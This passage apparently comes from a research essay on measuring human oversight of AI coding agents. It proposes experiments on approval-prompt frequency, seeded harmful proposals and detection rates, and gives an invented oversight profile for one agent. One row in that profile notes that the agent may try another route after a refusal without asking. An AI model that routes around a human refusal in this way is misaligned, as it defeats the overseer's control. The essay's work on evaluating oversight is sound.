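The hour-long experiment suggested earlier, which compares 20 prompts with 100, could also vary what the prompts show. Researchers would randomly assign developers to four groups, one for each combination of prompt count (20 or 100) and display (conventional or with an added explanation of the action's effects). Everyone would see the one harmful proposal and several odd but harmless ones. Researchers could measure coverage without participants by running a set of harmful commands through each group's permission settings and counting how many produce a prompt.

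| Result | What it would mean for approval frequency |
|---|---|
| Detection is the same with 20 and 100 prompts | Asking more often stops more harm whenever it raises coverage |
| Detection falls with 100 prompts by more than coverage rises | A higher frequency indicates less protection |
| Detection falls only with the conventional display | The meaning of a frequency depends on what the prompts show |
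| Only the display affects detection | Frequency matters only through coverage |

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose one group detects 14 per cent of harmful proposals, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, and another detects 25 per cent. With one seeded proposal per person, a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

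people in each group. Here that is 7.85 × (0.120 + 0.188) / 0.0121, or about 200. To compare 20 prompts with 100, researchers can combine the two displays, so four groups of 100 people would be enough. The same 400 people would also be enough to compare the displays. Finding out whether a better display helps more at one frequency than at the other would take about four times as many people, if that difference were also 11 points.

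Giving each person several seeds reduces the number of people needed, but the reduction is smaller when each person's answers are more consistent. With five seeds each, a group needs 200 × (1 + 4*ρ*) / 5 people, where *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers. That is 40 people if the answers are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) and 88 if *ρ* = 0.3. If each person catches either all five seeds or none (*ρ* = 1), the group still needs 200.

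More seeds also make harmful proposals more common. Even one seed is 5 per cent of 20 prompts but only 1 per cent of 100, so people who see fewer prompts might detect more simply because a larger share of their prompts is harmful. Agents that ask selectively also have this advantage in real use, so the main comparison should keep it. To test whether it explains a difference in detection, researchers could add a group with five seeds among 100 prompts, which matches the 5 per cent rate.

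### Does frequency add anything to the other measures?

Assessors use autonomy scales to rate deployments, not individual approvers, so a second study should compare deployments. Researchers would need about 85 deployments to detect a correlation of 0.3 between approval frequency and an outcome, with the same power and significance level. A sample of that size is feasible, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. But 68 per cent of those systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. If the deployments in a sample are too alike, even a useful measure will correlate only weakly with outcomes.

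In the first month, the researchers would record each deployment's approval frequency, coverage, detection rate, false refusal rate, review time and display. In the second month, they would count the harmful actions that took effect, plus the seeded ones that would have taken effect if the software had not blocked them. They would predict each deployment's count from the other first-month measures, then add approval frequency and see whether the predictions improved.

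The two months have to be separate because the share of harmful actions stopped equals coverage times detection. If all the figures came from the same actions, coverage and detection would fully determine that share, and approval frequency could add nothing. If frequency still adds nothing with separate months, an assessor who already knows the other figures can ignore it, though it might still affect the share stopped by changing coverage and detection.

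Following Campbell and Fiske, the study should measure at least two properties by at least two methods. Researchers could estimate a reviewer's ability to recognise harm and their readiness to refuse, once from seeded tests and once from an audit of real decisions. If the measures are sound, ability in the tests should correlate more strongly with ability in the audit than with readiness in the tests. More elaborate statistical models for such data often fail to produce a solution, according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, so a first study might publish only the correlations.

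Validation should produce a degree of validity, not a pass or a fail. Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough limits on it by squaring correlations. Suppose approval frequency correlated at 0.5 with the vendor's caution, which everyone agreed was irrelevant to control, and at 0.3 with the share of harm stopped. At least 25 per cent of the variation in approval frequency would then be irrelevant to control, and tentatively at least 9 per cent would reflect it. The share that reflects control would lie between 9 and 75 per cent, and further studies could narrow the range.

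### A profile instead of one number

Until such studies exist, a vendor or employer can report several measures side by side. The next table shows them for the coding agent that makes 200 tool calls a day. The number of calls, the approval frequency and the approval rate come from the original example, and the other results are invented. In this illustration, the employer ran 100 harmful test commands through the permission settings. It also showed the developer one harmful proposal and one odd but harmless proposal on each of 40 working days.

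| Entry | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of action | One tool call, 200 a day | Log |
| Approval frequency | 30% (60 of 200) | Log |
| Approval rate | 95% (57 of 60) | Log |
| Coverage of harmful actions | 60% (60 of 100; interval 50–69%) | Test of settings |
| Detection rate | 15% (6 of 40; interval 7–29%) | Seeded test |
| False refusal rate | 10% (4 of 40; interval 4–23%) | Seeded test |
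| Median waiting and review time | 2 minutes and 4 seconds | Log of when prompts appear, open and close |
| Information shown | The command and the agent's description, but not the affected files or backups | Inspection |
| After a refusal | The agent may try another route without asking | Test |
| Other human influence | About six corrections and one revised plan a day | Log |
| Harm that took effect | Three known cases in eight weeks, all repaired | Incident records |
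| Responsibility | The developer, who chose the settings and reviews them monthly | Named in writing |
| Valid until | One month, or any change to the model, tools or settings | Policy |

The developer refuses harmful proposals hardly more often than odd but harmless ones (*d′* is about 0.2), and the intervals for the two refusal rates overlap. Combining coverage and detection suggests that review stops about 9 per cent of harmful actions. An employer could respond by improving the display or blocking some commands outright. Raising approval frequency to 100 per cent would increase the share stopped to at most 15 per cent, unless detection also improved.

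A single score would hide this. If an assessor averaged the entries, a high approval frequency could make up for a detection rate of zero, even though approvals that catch no problems offer no protection. Hsu and colleagues keep their measures separate for a similar reason and set minimum results that good performance on other measures cannot offset. They also limit how long a claim remains valid. In their example, a T2 coding agent may open pull requests but not merge or deploy code, and its profile expires after a month or after any material change.

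### Gaming, cost and fairness

People can manipulate a profile as well as a count. A vendor can delay the "allow" button to lengthen review times, and reviewers can make trivial edits to look thorough or learn to recognise seeds by their style. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores and their school performance, the test is still valid, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. Training developers on seeded proposals is likewise welcome if they then catch more real mistakes. An employer can check by seeding new kinds of mistake. If a developer catches 80 per cent of the familiar kinds and 15 per cent of the new ones, they have learned to pass the test. Hsu and colleagues propose hidden, changing scenarios for comparing agents across institutions, and an employer could hide and vary its seeds in the same way.

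Two extra prompts a day take a developer less than a minute, even at 20 seconds each. Writing believable proposals and making certain that the software blocks them takes more work. A mistake in the blocking could turn a test into a real deletion. Seeding is also risky because a developer who expects tests may allow a harmful command, believing the software will block it.

Seeded tests involve some deception, and employers could use them to punish people. Hsu and colleagues say they need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. One reason is that an individual score can be too imprecise to judge a person fairly. If a developer catches 3 of 20 seeds, the measured detection rate is 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 36 per cent. A low score may also be the employer's fault, if they chose the display and expect the developer to answer 200 prompts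 a day. It would be fairer to tell developers in advance that tests will occur, report results for the team, and use them to change the workload or the prompts before blaming anyone.

### Outcomes other than harm

Most of the experiments measure harm or error because researchers can count them. But an agent can avoid every harm and still give people something they did not want. To measure whether people get what they want, researchers could assign participants different aims and check whether the results differ accordingly. This test would expose the problem with take-it-or-leave-it proposals described earlier, where developers who wanted quite different changes all approved the same one.

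Responsibility needs a different test, such as interviewing approvers a few days later about what an action did, why they allowed it and who would answer for a mistake. Independent raters could then compare the answers with the log. There is no agreed standard yet for how much an approver would have to remember or understand to pass.

These outcomes can conflict. An automatic filter whose decisions nobody can explain may prevent more harm than a committee that can explain every decision. Cronbach and Meehl warn that people can't validate a measure together unless they largely share a theory of the property it measures. For example, if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces one may count against the test for the other. Jacobs and Wallach found the same problem in debates about fair algorithms, where disputes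 that appeared to be about formulas were about values.

Someone who takes control to mean the right to refuse may be satisfied with an approval frequency of 100 per cent. Someone who takes it to mean the ability to prevent harm will want detection rates, and someone who cares most about responsibility will want the interviews. More data can't settle which of them is right, but a paper that proposes an autonomy scale can state which meaning its levels are supposed to measure, so that a regulator who uses another meaning knows to ask for different evidence.
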